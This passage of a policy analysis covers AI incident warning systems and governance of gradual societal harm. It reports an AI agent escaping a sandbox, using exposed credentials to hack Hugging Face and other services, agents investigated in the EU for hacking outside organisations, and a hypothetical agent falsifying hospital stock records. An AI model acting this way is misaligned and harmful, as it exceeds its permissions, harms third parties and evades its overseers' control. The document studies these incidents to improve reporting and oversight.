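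The attack on Hugging Face took place between 9 and 13 July. One agent was in the company's system for about two and a half days before it carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

Outsiders learned about this incident in stages. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company promised to contact any partners or customers whose data it found to be affected. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Three days later, it promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026).

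OpenAI named Artifactory on 28 July. By then the story had changed. The agent had used an access point left unsecured by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and had not broken into Modal itself, according to a corrected account quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI also revealed that the agent had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

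Some of these companies may have received private warnings earlier, which a public timeline would not show. But anyone else running Artifactory had a reason to want the news before 28 July. The Australian case happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a shared record of agents getting past access blocks might have made people take the later signs more seriously.

### From detection to publication

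A warning system has to get six things done, roughly in this order:

1. *Detection.* Somebody notices odd behaviour and works out that an AI system is behind it. Hugging Face did this largely with AI of its own.
2. *Classification.* The developer or a regulator decides whether the event is serious enough to report.
3. *Notification.* A short message goes to the governments and companies that may be at risk.
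4. *Joint analysis.* The people who hold different pieces of evidence put them together.
5. *Response.* Developers stop the system, and its targets repair theirs.
6. *Publication.* Everyone else finds out enough to avoid the same mistake.

These steps need not happen in strict order. In July, publication began before the joint analysis had finished. A first warning should go out before people agree on how to classify the incident.

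### What counts as serious, and how soon

The OECD's 2024 definitions distinguish an AI incident, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A serious incident involves death or grave harm to health, rights, property, communities, the environment or critical infrastructure. The worst category is an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope, and the thirty-country case would probably qualify as one.

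The EU's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's, but the EU attaches legal duties to it. The table lists the AI Act deadlines that lawmakers adopted in 2024, before the 2026 amendments.

| Text | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework (2025) | Incidents and hazards; 29 items of information, seven of them compulsory | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for widespread breaches or critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
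| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice for those models (2025, voluntary) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2) | Significant incidents at essential and important services | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller report |

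The July break-in caused no deaths and didn't shut down a hospital, so it is doubtful that it met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. It fits the code's cybersecurity category much better. The Australian case looks more like what the OECD calls a hazard, since nobody has identified any harm beyond the access. Near misses like these are the most useful warnings a government could get, because there is still time to act on them, but the EU's reporting duties mostly don't cover them.

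Health officials dealt with this problem by considering the harm an outbreak could cause as well as the harm it has already done. Under the International Health Regulations, a country assesses an outbreak with four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it might spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. A similar rule for AI would have required a warning about the attack on Hugging Face before the full damage was known, because the attack was unusual and an uncontrolled AI agent can reach computers in other countries within seconds.

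The European deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so weak monitoring delays both the report and any response. The reports go to European authorities, which have no general duty under these rules to pass them to a government in Africa or Asia.

### One incident in three countries

Suppose an American developer is testing a new model on a Monday when one of its agents gets onto the internet. It uses a stolen password to enter software that a Dutch company supplies to hospital pharmacies in the Netherlands and Kenya. The agent's task was to make a supply chain look efficient, and it starts changing stock records.

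Suppose that on Tuesday night a pharmacist in Nairobi sees that the stock system shows 400 doses of insulin when there are 30 on the shelf. She reports a software fault. The developer's monitoring has flagged some strange traffic, which an engineer will look at in the morning. Detection could stall for days because each side has only part of the evidence, and the pharmacist's part doesn't look like an AI incident.

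The Dutch company finds the intrusion on Wednesday, before any patient has been harmed. The developer's lawyers argue that nothing serious has happened, while its safety team wants to tell everybody. If the rules define a serious incident only by the harm it has caused, the lawyers have the stronger argument, and the incident won't be classified as serious until a patient misses a dose.

The Dutch company gives its national cybersecurity authority a first warning within 24 hours, and the developer informs the US government, but nobody has a duty to tell Kenya. A Dutch official who wants to help may not know whom to call, and a message sent to the Kenyan foreign ministry on Thursday still has to reach a pharmacy. This last step is easy to overlook. In 1995, Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who briefly took the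 rocket for a possible missile attack.

The next delay could come during joint analysis. The developer has the agent's logs, the Dutch company knows which records changed, and the hospitals know what is on their shelves. The developer refuses to hand over the logs because they would reveal how an unreleased model works. A testing institute that both sides trust could read the logs on the developer's premises and report only what the agent did.

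The hospitals can respond without an explanation. They need only a one-sentence instruction to count the insulin by hand and ignore the screen. If the first alert had given practical instructions and left the explanation for later, Kenya could have been safe by Wednesday evening.

Publication can then wait until the Dutch company has fixed the vulnerability, but it probably shouldn't wait until the lawyers are comfortable. A brief notice within a week and a full report within two months would be reasonable, with corrections as the facts change, as they did in the Modal case.

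### What a severity scale would add

Nuclear regulators rate events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated 7. A journalist or minister who knows nothing about reactors can use the rating to judge how serious a foreign event is, which is useful when rumours are spreading.

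Ratings on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale are meant to communicate how serious an event is, and they are a poor basis for decisions in an emergency. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at 4 on the second day, 5 after a week and 7 after a month, so waiting for the final rating would have delayed evacuation far too long. Governments also rate their own events, so a similar scale for AI incidents would depend on their honesty.

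INES can also rank near misses. Assessors consider how bad the accident could have been and how many independent safety layers were still working. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. No radiation escaped, but the event was rated level 3.

Both judgements are much harder for AI. Engineers know how much radioactive material a reactor contains, but nobody can calculate the worst thing OpenAI's agents might have done with another week on the internet. Counting the remaining layers is also difficult. The sandbox failed and Hugging Face's detection eventually worked, but a more capable model might have defeated both in the same way, so they may not have been independent. A fault in a model can also appear in every copy at once.

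An AI incident scale would probably work better with two ratings, one for the harm done and one for the safeguards that failed. Both 2026 break-ins would get a low rating for harm. The July one would get a higher rating for failed safeguards, since the agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape and then moved through several companies' services. Assessors could also state how sure they are, which a single number doesn't show.

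### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are home to most of the leading developers, so warnings between them matter more than any others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Separating the two issues was sensible, because an alert system that depended on progress in the chip dispute would seldom work.

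The United States and China announced an agreement at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical, side by side. Both governments committed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The United States calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while China calls it AI and promises the exchange "in November 2026".

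The channel still has no rules for its use. Public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, cites people close to the talks who said there was too little time to settle the details and expected to take them up in November. According to the commentary, an agreement would have to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report (华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

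President Trump was less interested in details. He told reporters "I'm not looking to open it up" because the United States was at least a year ahead of China (KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*). A channel could still be useful, since an American official could warn China that an agent is attacking a certain kind of server without revealing anything about how the model works.

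On 10 November Bessent still expected the United States and China to set up the alert channel and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the November exchange took place in a loose sense.

The meeting between Trump and Xi produced little that anyone could use in an incident. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but he also described the agreement as covering only "major" military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.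 relations*, 2026). Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but admitted that the two had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

Neither Bessent's account of the meeting nor the Chinese one mentions the incident channel. As of 6 December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working or that officials have held a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

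Countries may be able to build a warning system gradually, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War. They opened their hotline in 1963 and only in 1971 agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that might start a war. The hotline was worth having even before that duty existed, but such a line works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they have an emergency. Monthly test messages and an occasional exercise would be an easy way to start one.

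### Why people keep quiet

Reporting an AI incident helps others but often harms the developer or government that reports it. A workable system would have to change this, and the Paris Declaration's promise to report incidents does not.

Secrecy is sometimes justified. If OpenAI had described the flaw in Artifactory to 193 governments before the program's maker could repair it, some of those governments might have exploited it. Sending alerts in stages would reduce this risk. The maker would get the technical details at once, possible targets would get instructions for protecting themselves, and everyone else would get a full account after the repair. Security researchers handle software flaws in roughly this way.

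*Legal liability* also discourages companies from reporting incidents, because a frank report could become evidence against them in court. American aviation has partly solved this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

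A neutral office could take confidential reports of AI near misses on terms similar to those in aviation. The arrangement would work less well for AI because there are thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. If a report described an escaped model, people would soon work out which company it came from, even with the name removed. Legal protection would therefore matter more than anonymity. The law could keep the report out of court while still letting victims prove the same facts with other evidence.

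The fear of *commercial harm* is realistic too. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported the omicron coronavirus variant, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Similarly, in June 2026, news of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards led to its withdrawal. A developer that finds a comparable weakness now has a reason to fix it quietly. Governments could promise that a prompt report will not by itself lead to a withdrawal, and make the penalty for hiding an incident much larger than the losses from reporting one. But governments are unlikely to give up the power to act in a real emergency, so the promise could not be absolute.

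Too many reports would also be a problem. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) cites data from the OECD's incident monitor that show recorded incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news coverage, so some of the increase reflects journalists' growing interest in AI. Still, the 2024 total is more than 20 incidents a day, and officials who received an alert for each would soon stop reading them. Countries should send urgent warnings about only a few incidents, state how certain they are in each warning, and clearly cancel any that turn out to be wrong.

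The same neutral office could do this sorting. It would need a small team on duty at all hours, engineers who can read an agent's logs, and permission to ask a government about a rumour without accusing it of anything. The World Health Organization can already ask governments about rumoured outbreaks, and they have to give a first reply within 24 hours. The UN has kept a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents since 2024, so an AI office would not have to build a contact list from scratch. The testing institutes in NAAIMES have the engineers, but China is not a member, so alerts about Chinese models would have to come through the channel with Washington or through the UN.

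## How could a framework govern gradual harm to society?

Thresholds and warning systems depend on an event, such as a large training run, a failed test or an escaped agent. Some harms to society involve no such event. They build up through millions of lawful, often useful decisions, and by the time anyone can measure them, it is hard to say who caused them.

### A harm that passes every test

Suppose a country has 2,000 accounting firms, and each takes on five trainees a year, who learn the job by drafting accounts. The firms start using AI for this work, and each now hires four trainees a year, so the country trains 8,000 accountants a year instead of 10,000. Nobody has lost a job, but after five years, 10,000 young people have missed the usual way into the profession. Some years later, the firms run short of experienced staff who can spot an AI's mistakes.

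Tests before release would not have prevented this. Four companies supply the firms, so withdrawing any one model would only send its customers to the other three. The shortage appears years after the models came out, and each firm made one small, reasonable decision. Testers would have counted the ability that causes the problem as a success, because customers want a model that drafts accounts well.

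Bengio and colleagues point out that the same uses of AI often both create risks for workers and raise productivity, and that tests on realistic work tasks may not predict what happens to jobs or wages. The effect on jobs and wages depends partly on which tasks an employer automates. When software does the expert parts of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment tends to rise and wages tend to fall. When it does the beginners' parts, as in the accounting firms, wages tend to rise and employment tends to fall.

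Researchers have begun to find something similar in real employment data. In the United States, employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen among younger workers since ChatGPT's release, but has held steady or risen among older ones. British firms with high exposure to AI have slowed their hiring, particularly of junior staff. Yet national studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment. These results are compatible, because a fall in one small group can be too small to show up in a national total. But the younger workers may also have found good work elsewhere. Alexopoulos (2026), an external deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, noted that earlier transformative innovations disrupted workers' lives without causing net job losses. A framework would therefore have to establish that harm exists before doing much about it.

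*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "diffusion effects" for effects of widespread use that nobody can predict from a single model. These include slow changes, a subtle flaw that spreads everywhere because one model dominates, and chain reactions among AI agents in linked markets.

Developers also report little about the social effects they could measure before release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports and 248 later sources for coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The companies' own reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining on bias and the environment. The study excluded inequality and effects on users' jobs because these depend on how people use a model. In interviews, developers gave social disclosures low priority unless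 they helped to sell the product or the rules required them.

### What developers must assess in the EU

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed binding duties on this subject. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way of meeting these duties, according to the European Commission. Its full text on systemic risk is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. A company that signs must always assess four risks:

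- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

For each of these, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. It goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable by criteria it set beforehand.

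The company must also draw up a list of other possible risks. The Code's examples include risks to critical infrastructure, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. The company has to consider these risks, but it decides which of them count as systemic, and only those get the full analysis. Jobs and competition are not among the examples, although a broad reading of "economic security" could include them.

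The case of the missing trainees would probably be excluded at this stage. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and an older, cheaper model can also draft accounts. The Code lists supporting signs of systemic risk, including that the harm happens quickly and that a small number of people can trigger it, but this harm involved 2,000 firms over five years. Wide reach is another sign and would support including the case, but it can't make up for the missing link to advanced capabilities.

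The manipulation category has a gap as well. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, in the text and in their own views. If a hundred million people wrote with the same assistant, public debate could narrow without anybody planning it, which "strategic distortion" describes poorly. The EU's transparency rules, in force since 2 August 2026, require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and deepfakes to be labelled, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These rules help against deception, but people who write with an assistant already know it is an AI.

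This narrow scope was deliberate. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and asked the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models. The limit is defensible, because a model's developer doesn't control hiring at 2,000 accounting firms, and a duty to assess every risk would mostly produce paperwork.

Other EU laws fill only part of the gap. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover software that sorts job applications. They can protect an applicant from unfair rejection, but they don't help when a job is never created. In July, the European Commission announced that the EU had postponed these rules to 2 December 2027. Competition authorities can act against mergers and abuses of market power, but a supplier can become indispensable to hospitals without merging or abusing its power, by selling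 a good product.

### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has concentrated on agents that escaped, which is consistent with the drafters' priorities. The European Commission prefers to hold technical talks first and use its formal powers only if those fail. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the Commission gained these powers, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

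By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. By then, campaigners were urging EU leaders to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

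The procedure for fines was still in draft in October. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, with a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Such a long period would suit slow harms, if the duties covered them.

The Office is also understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even that number would leave few people to study gradual harms, such as the effects of AI on trainee accountants.

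### Indicators, company data and impact assessments

A framework could start with a few indicators that every country measures the same way. Useful indicators for the accountants would be the share of firms that use AI to draft accounts, the number of new trainees and their pay. If trainee hiring fell in countries where firms use AI heavily and held up elsewhere, AI would be a more likely cause of the fall than a recession. Researchers can seldom make this comparison now. Bengio and colleagues explain that most studies use "exposure", which measures whether AI could affect a job's tasks, because data on actual use by occupation is scarce, especially outside the United States. Governments need only agree on definitions and exchange the results, as their statistics offices already do for unemployment.

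AI companies could supply some of the missing data, since they can see which tasks people give their models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions published research of this kind, including work by Anthropic. A framework could call for the same yearly summary from every large developer, with counts by task, occupation and country, leaving out any group so small that someone in it could be identified.

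Logs of AI use would show accountants asking for drafts, but not that their firm had hired one fewer trainee, so a statistics office would have to compare the logs with employment records. The logs would also leave out people who don't use generative AI, some of whom may lose work to AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives an estimate of 6.8 billion non-users and argues that research on AI's effects should include them.

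International agreement matters more for company data than for indicators. The EU could perhaps require these summaries from companies that want access to its market, but Kenya would struggle to force an American developer to hand over figures about Kenyan users. An agreement could require the developer's home government to collect the data and give each country the figures about its own users. Otherwise, countries have to rely on voluntary promises like the one companies made in New Delhi.

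*Impact assessments* are more familiar. From 2 December 2027, public bodies and some private companies in the EU will have to assess the effects on people's rights before they use certain high-risk systems. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January, Uuk reports. This should help a person whose benefits depend on a faulty scoring tool. But an assessment by one user, like a test of one model, can miss gradual harm that adds up across many users. Each accounting firm could truthfully report that it was hiring one trainee fewer, which would seem harmless on its own. A ministry would have to assess the whole profession every year or two. It could do this without an international agreement, though it would benefit from other countries' methods.

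### Rehearsing the loss of a supplier

A stress test examines what would happen to an institution under a specific, severe but plausible event. The American order of June 2026 could serve as the scenario, since ordinary customers went without Fable 5 for about 19 days.

Suppose a hospital books 1,000 appointments a day with AI, and its remaining staff can book 300 by hand. If the AI system fails for 19 days, 13,300 patients will be waiting when it is restored. If the restored system can handle 200 bookings a day on top of normal demand, the hospital will need another 67 days to clear the backlog, so the outage will disrupt bookings for almost three months in total.

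The hospital should repeat the test because people lose skills they stop using, and a hospital that can manage without AI this year may not be able to in three years. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was 6% lower three months after they began using it.

National tests can also miss a shared weakness. In the thirty-country case, every hospital might name the same backup supplier and pass, even though that supplier could not serve them all if they switched to it on the same morning. Only a joint exercise would expose this. Governments would have to agree on a scenario and exchange results confidentially, which they could do without a treaty. They would also need to know how much spare capacity the suppliers have, and a foreign supplier might refuse to tell them unless its own government took part.

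Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the June withdrawal to the links between banks during the 2008 financial crisis and called for redundancy and diversity, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. He said that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," and most dependence does arise without wrongdoing.

### Counting suppliers

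Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If four companies supply hospitals with AI models and have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The index can also measure dependence on the same suppliers. If each hospital uses one supplier and market shares are measured by number of hospitals, a score of 3,000 means a 30% chance that two hospitals picked at random have the same supplier.

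But hospitals can share more than the company whose name is on the contract.

| What the hospitals share | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 3,000 |
| Cloud provider, if the suppliers with 40, 20 and 10% all rent from one company and the other has its own | 70 and 30% | 5,800 |
| Government able to order a withdrawal, if all four suppliers are American | 100% | 10,000 |

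The last row of the table would have mattered most under the June order, while the middle row would matter most if a data centre failed. Replacing the four suppliers with ten equal ones would cut the index for models to 1,000, but it would not help the hospitals if all ten rented from the same cloud provider.

The index also treats every use alike, whether a hospital uses a model to schedule operations or to write its newsletter. It doesn't account for how quickly customers can switch, or for open models that hospitals run on their own computers and could keep using after a withdrawal. A regulator should therefore use the index to decide where to run stress tests, not to replace them.

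Cooperation between competition authorities would help with mergers. If the suppliers with 20% and 10% of the market merged, the index would rise to 3,400. If both were American, small countries that depended on them would have little power to stop the merger. Authorities can already exchange opinions and public data freely, but they usually need the companies' consent or a legal agreement to share confidential company documents.

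### Help for workers

Governments often propose retraining, but Bengio and colleagues report that studies of its effectiveness show mixed results. Alternatives include income support and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Countries can run and fund all three themselves.

The EU also has a fund that helps pay for training and job searches after large redundancies, generally of at least 200 people. People who were never hired as trainees would get nothing from it, because they were not made redundant. A scheme for gradual harm would have to start when an indicator changed, for example when entry-level hiring in a profession had fallen for two years running.

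An international agreement is necessary only when money has to cross borders, for example to help call centre workers in Kingston who lose their jobs to an American bank's chatbot. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI could weaken the incentive to send such work abroad, which has helped poorer countries develop. Compensation would require a negotiated fund with willing donors, and is probably the least likely of these tools to appear soon.

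### What changed in finance after 2008

Before the financial crisis, supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time, much as AI regulators now examine models. Each bank could look sound even though many held the same bad mortgage investments and owed one another money. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, neither regulators nor other banks could quickly work out who would lose money.

One useful remedy was a global system of 20-character codes, which governments set up to identify the companies in financial transactions so that supervisors could add up exposures across banks. Hospitals would benefit from a similar system for AI, because they can't tell from a booking program's name which model or cloud service it runs on.

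Supervisors also began to test banks together. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested 19 large banks against the same hypothetical recession and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. New international rules, known as Basel III, then required large banks to hold more capital to absorb losses. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that Carney's support for those rules angered the head of JPMorgan Chase. The EU created a board to monitor the whole financial system that could issue warnings but not orders.

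Stress tests can also give false reassurance. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test in July 2010, and four months later the country needed a bailout. An AI stress test that assumed an outage of only one hour would be similarly misleading.

Financial supervisors are now applying some of these methods to AI. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board asked for comments on 12 sound practices for banks and other financial institutions that adopt AI. Most participants at a workshop run by Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, and its partners agreed that AI could increase risks to financial stability without suitable precautions. Since January 2025, EU banks and insurers have had to keep registers of their technology suppliers, and supervisors have named some of those suppliers as critical. Extending the registers to hospitals and benefits agencies would perhaps be the quickest way to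 map the thirty-country case. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which could combine such maps across countries.

The comparison with banking works well for dependence and linked failures, but much less well for the other societal risks. A bank's capital can absorb almost any kind of loss because all its losses are in money. A hospital that depends on AI needs trained staff and a working backup in case the system fails, and no reserve would repair public debate. The banking reforms also followed an obvious crisis. Chatham House suggests that durable AI governance may likewise emerge only after a crisis, in which case harms that never cause one might not lead to such governance.

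### Is societal risk too broad for a treaty?

The case against binding treaty limits on most gradual harms is convincing. Elections normally decide policy on jobs, speech and market power. A government that wants firms to hire more trainees may have to accept slower productivity growth, and voters in different countries will reasonably make different choices. Governments could use a treaty duty to prevent "harm to public debate" as a legal justification for censorship. No inspector could determine whether a country had kept a promise to protect employment from AI.

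These are much weaker reasons not to measure gradual harms. European and North American governments faced a similar problem with acid rain. Their 1979 convention on air pollution across borders, which included the Soviet Union and the United States, set no limits on emissions. Its first protocol, in 1984, paid for shared monitoring, and governments first agreed to cut sulphur a year later. They didn't have to agree on who should pay for cleaner power stations before they agreed to measure the pollution. Chatham House argues that international agreements on AI cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk.

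Choosing what to measure is also political. Trainee numbers would make AI in accounting look harmful, while the cost of preparing a tax return might make it look beneficial, so a fair monitor would publish both. For public debate, measuring what chatbots write would be safer than measuring what citizens think. Governments might also use monitoring as an excuse to do nothing. An agreement could make this less likely by requiring a meeting whenever an indicator passed a set level, while leaving each government free to decide what to do.

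A wider approach has some support. In *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, The Elders (a group of former leaders) and other signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, call for AI safety to include AI's social, political and economic impact. Governments still focus mostly on other risks. Uuk reports that when the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact in November, its technology chief cited the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of why one was needed.

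The table compares the six societal risks with the main instruments in place in early December 2026.

| Risk | Current instruments | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | National labour law and income support; companies' voluntary pledge to share usage data | Little comparable data on AI use by occupation; help that starts with redundancies misses people whom firms never hire |
| Manipulation of public debate | Compulsory assessment under the EU Code; EU labelling rules; Council of Europe Convention, once in force | Gradual shifts in opinion that nobody planned; no shared programme of chatbot audits |
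| Concentration of power | National and EU competition law; a risk that developers must consider under the EU Code | Developers decide whether it counts as systemic; small countries have little say over foreign mergers |
| Dependence on a few suppliers | EU registers of technology suppliers, for finance only | No equivalent international register for public services, joint stress test or notice period for withdrawals |
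| Linked failures of critical systems | EU cybersecurity reporting; compulsory assessment of cyberattack risks under the EU Code | Accidental failures that start with a shared supplier and spread between sectors and countries |
| Loss of human control | Compulsory assessment under the EU Code; the Commission's enforcement powers; voluntary Seoul and Paris commitments | Doubt about escapes during testing; no shared limit that binds the leading American and Chinese developers |
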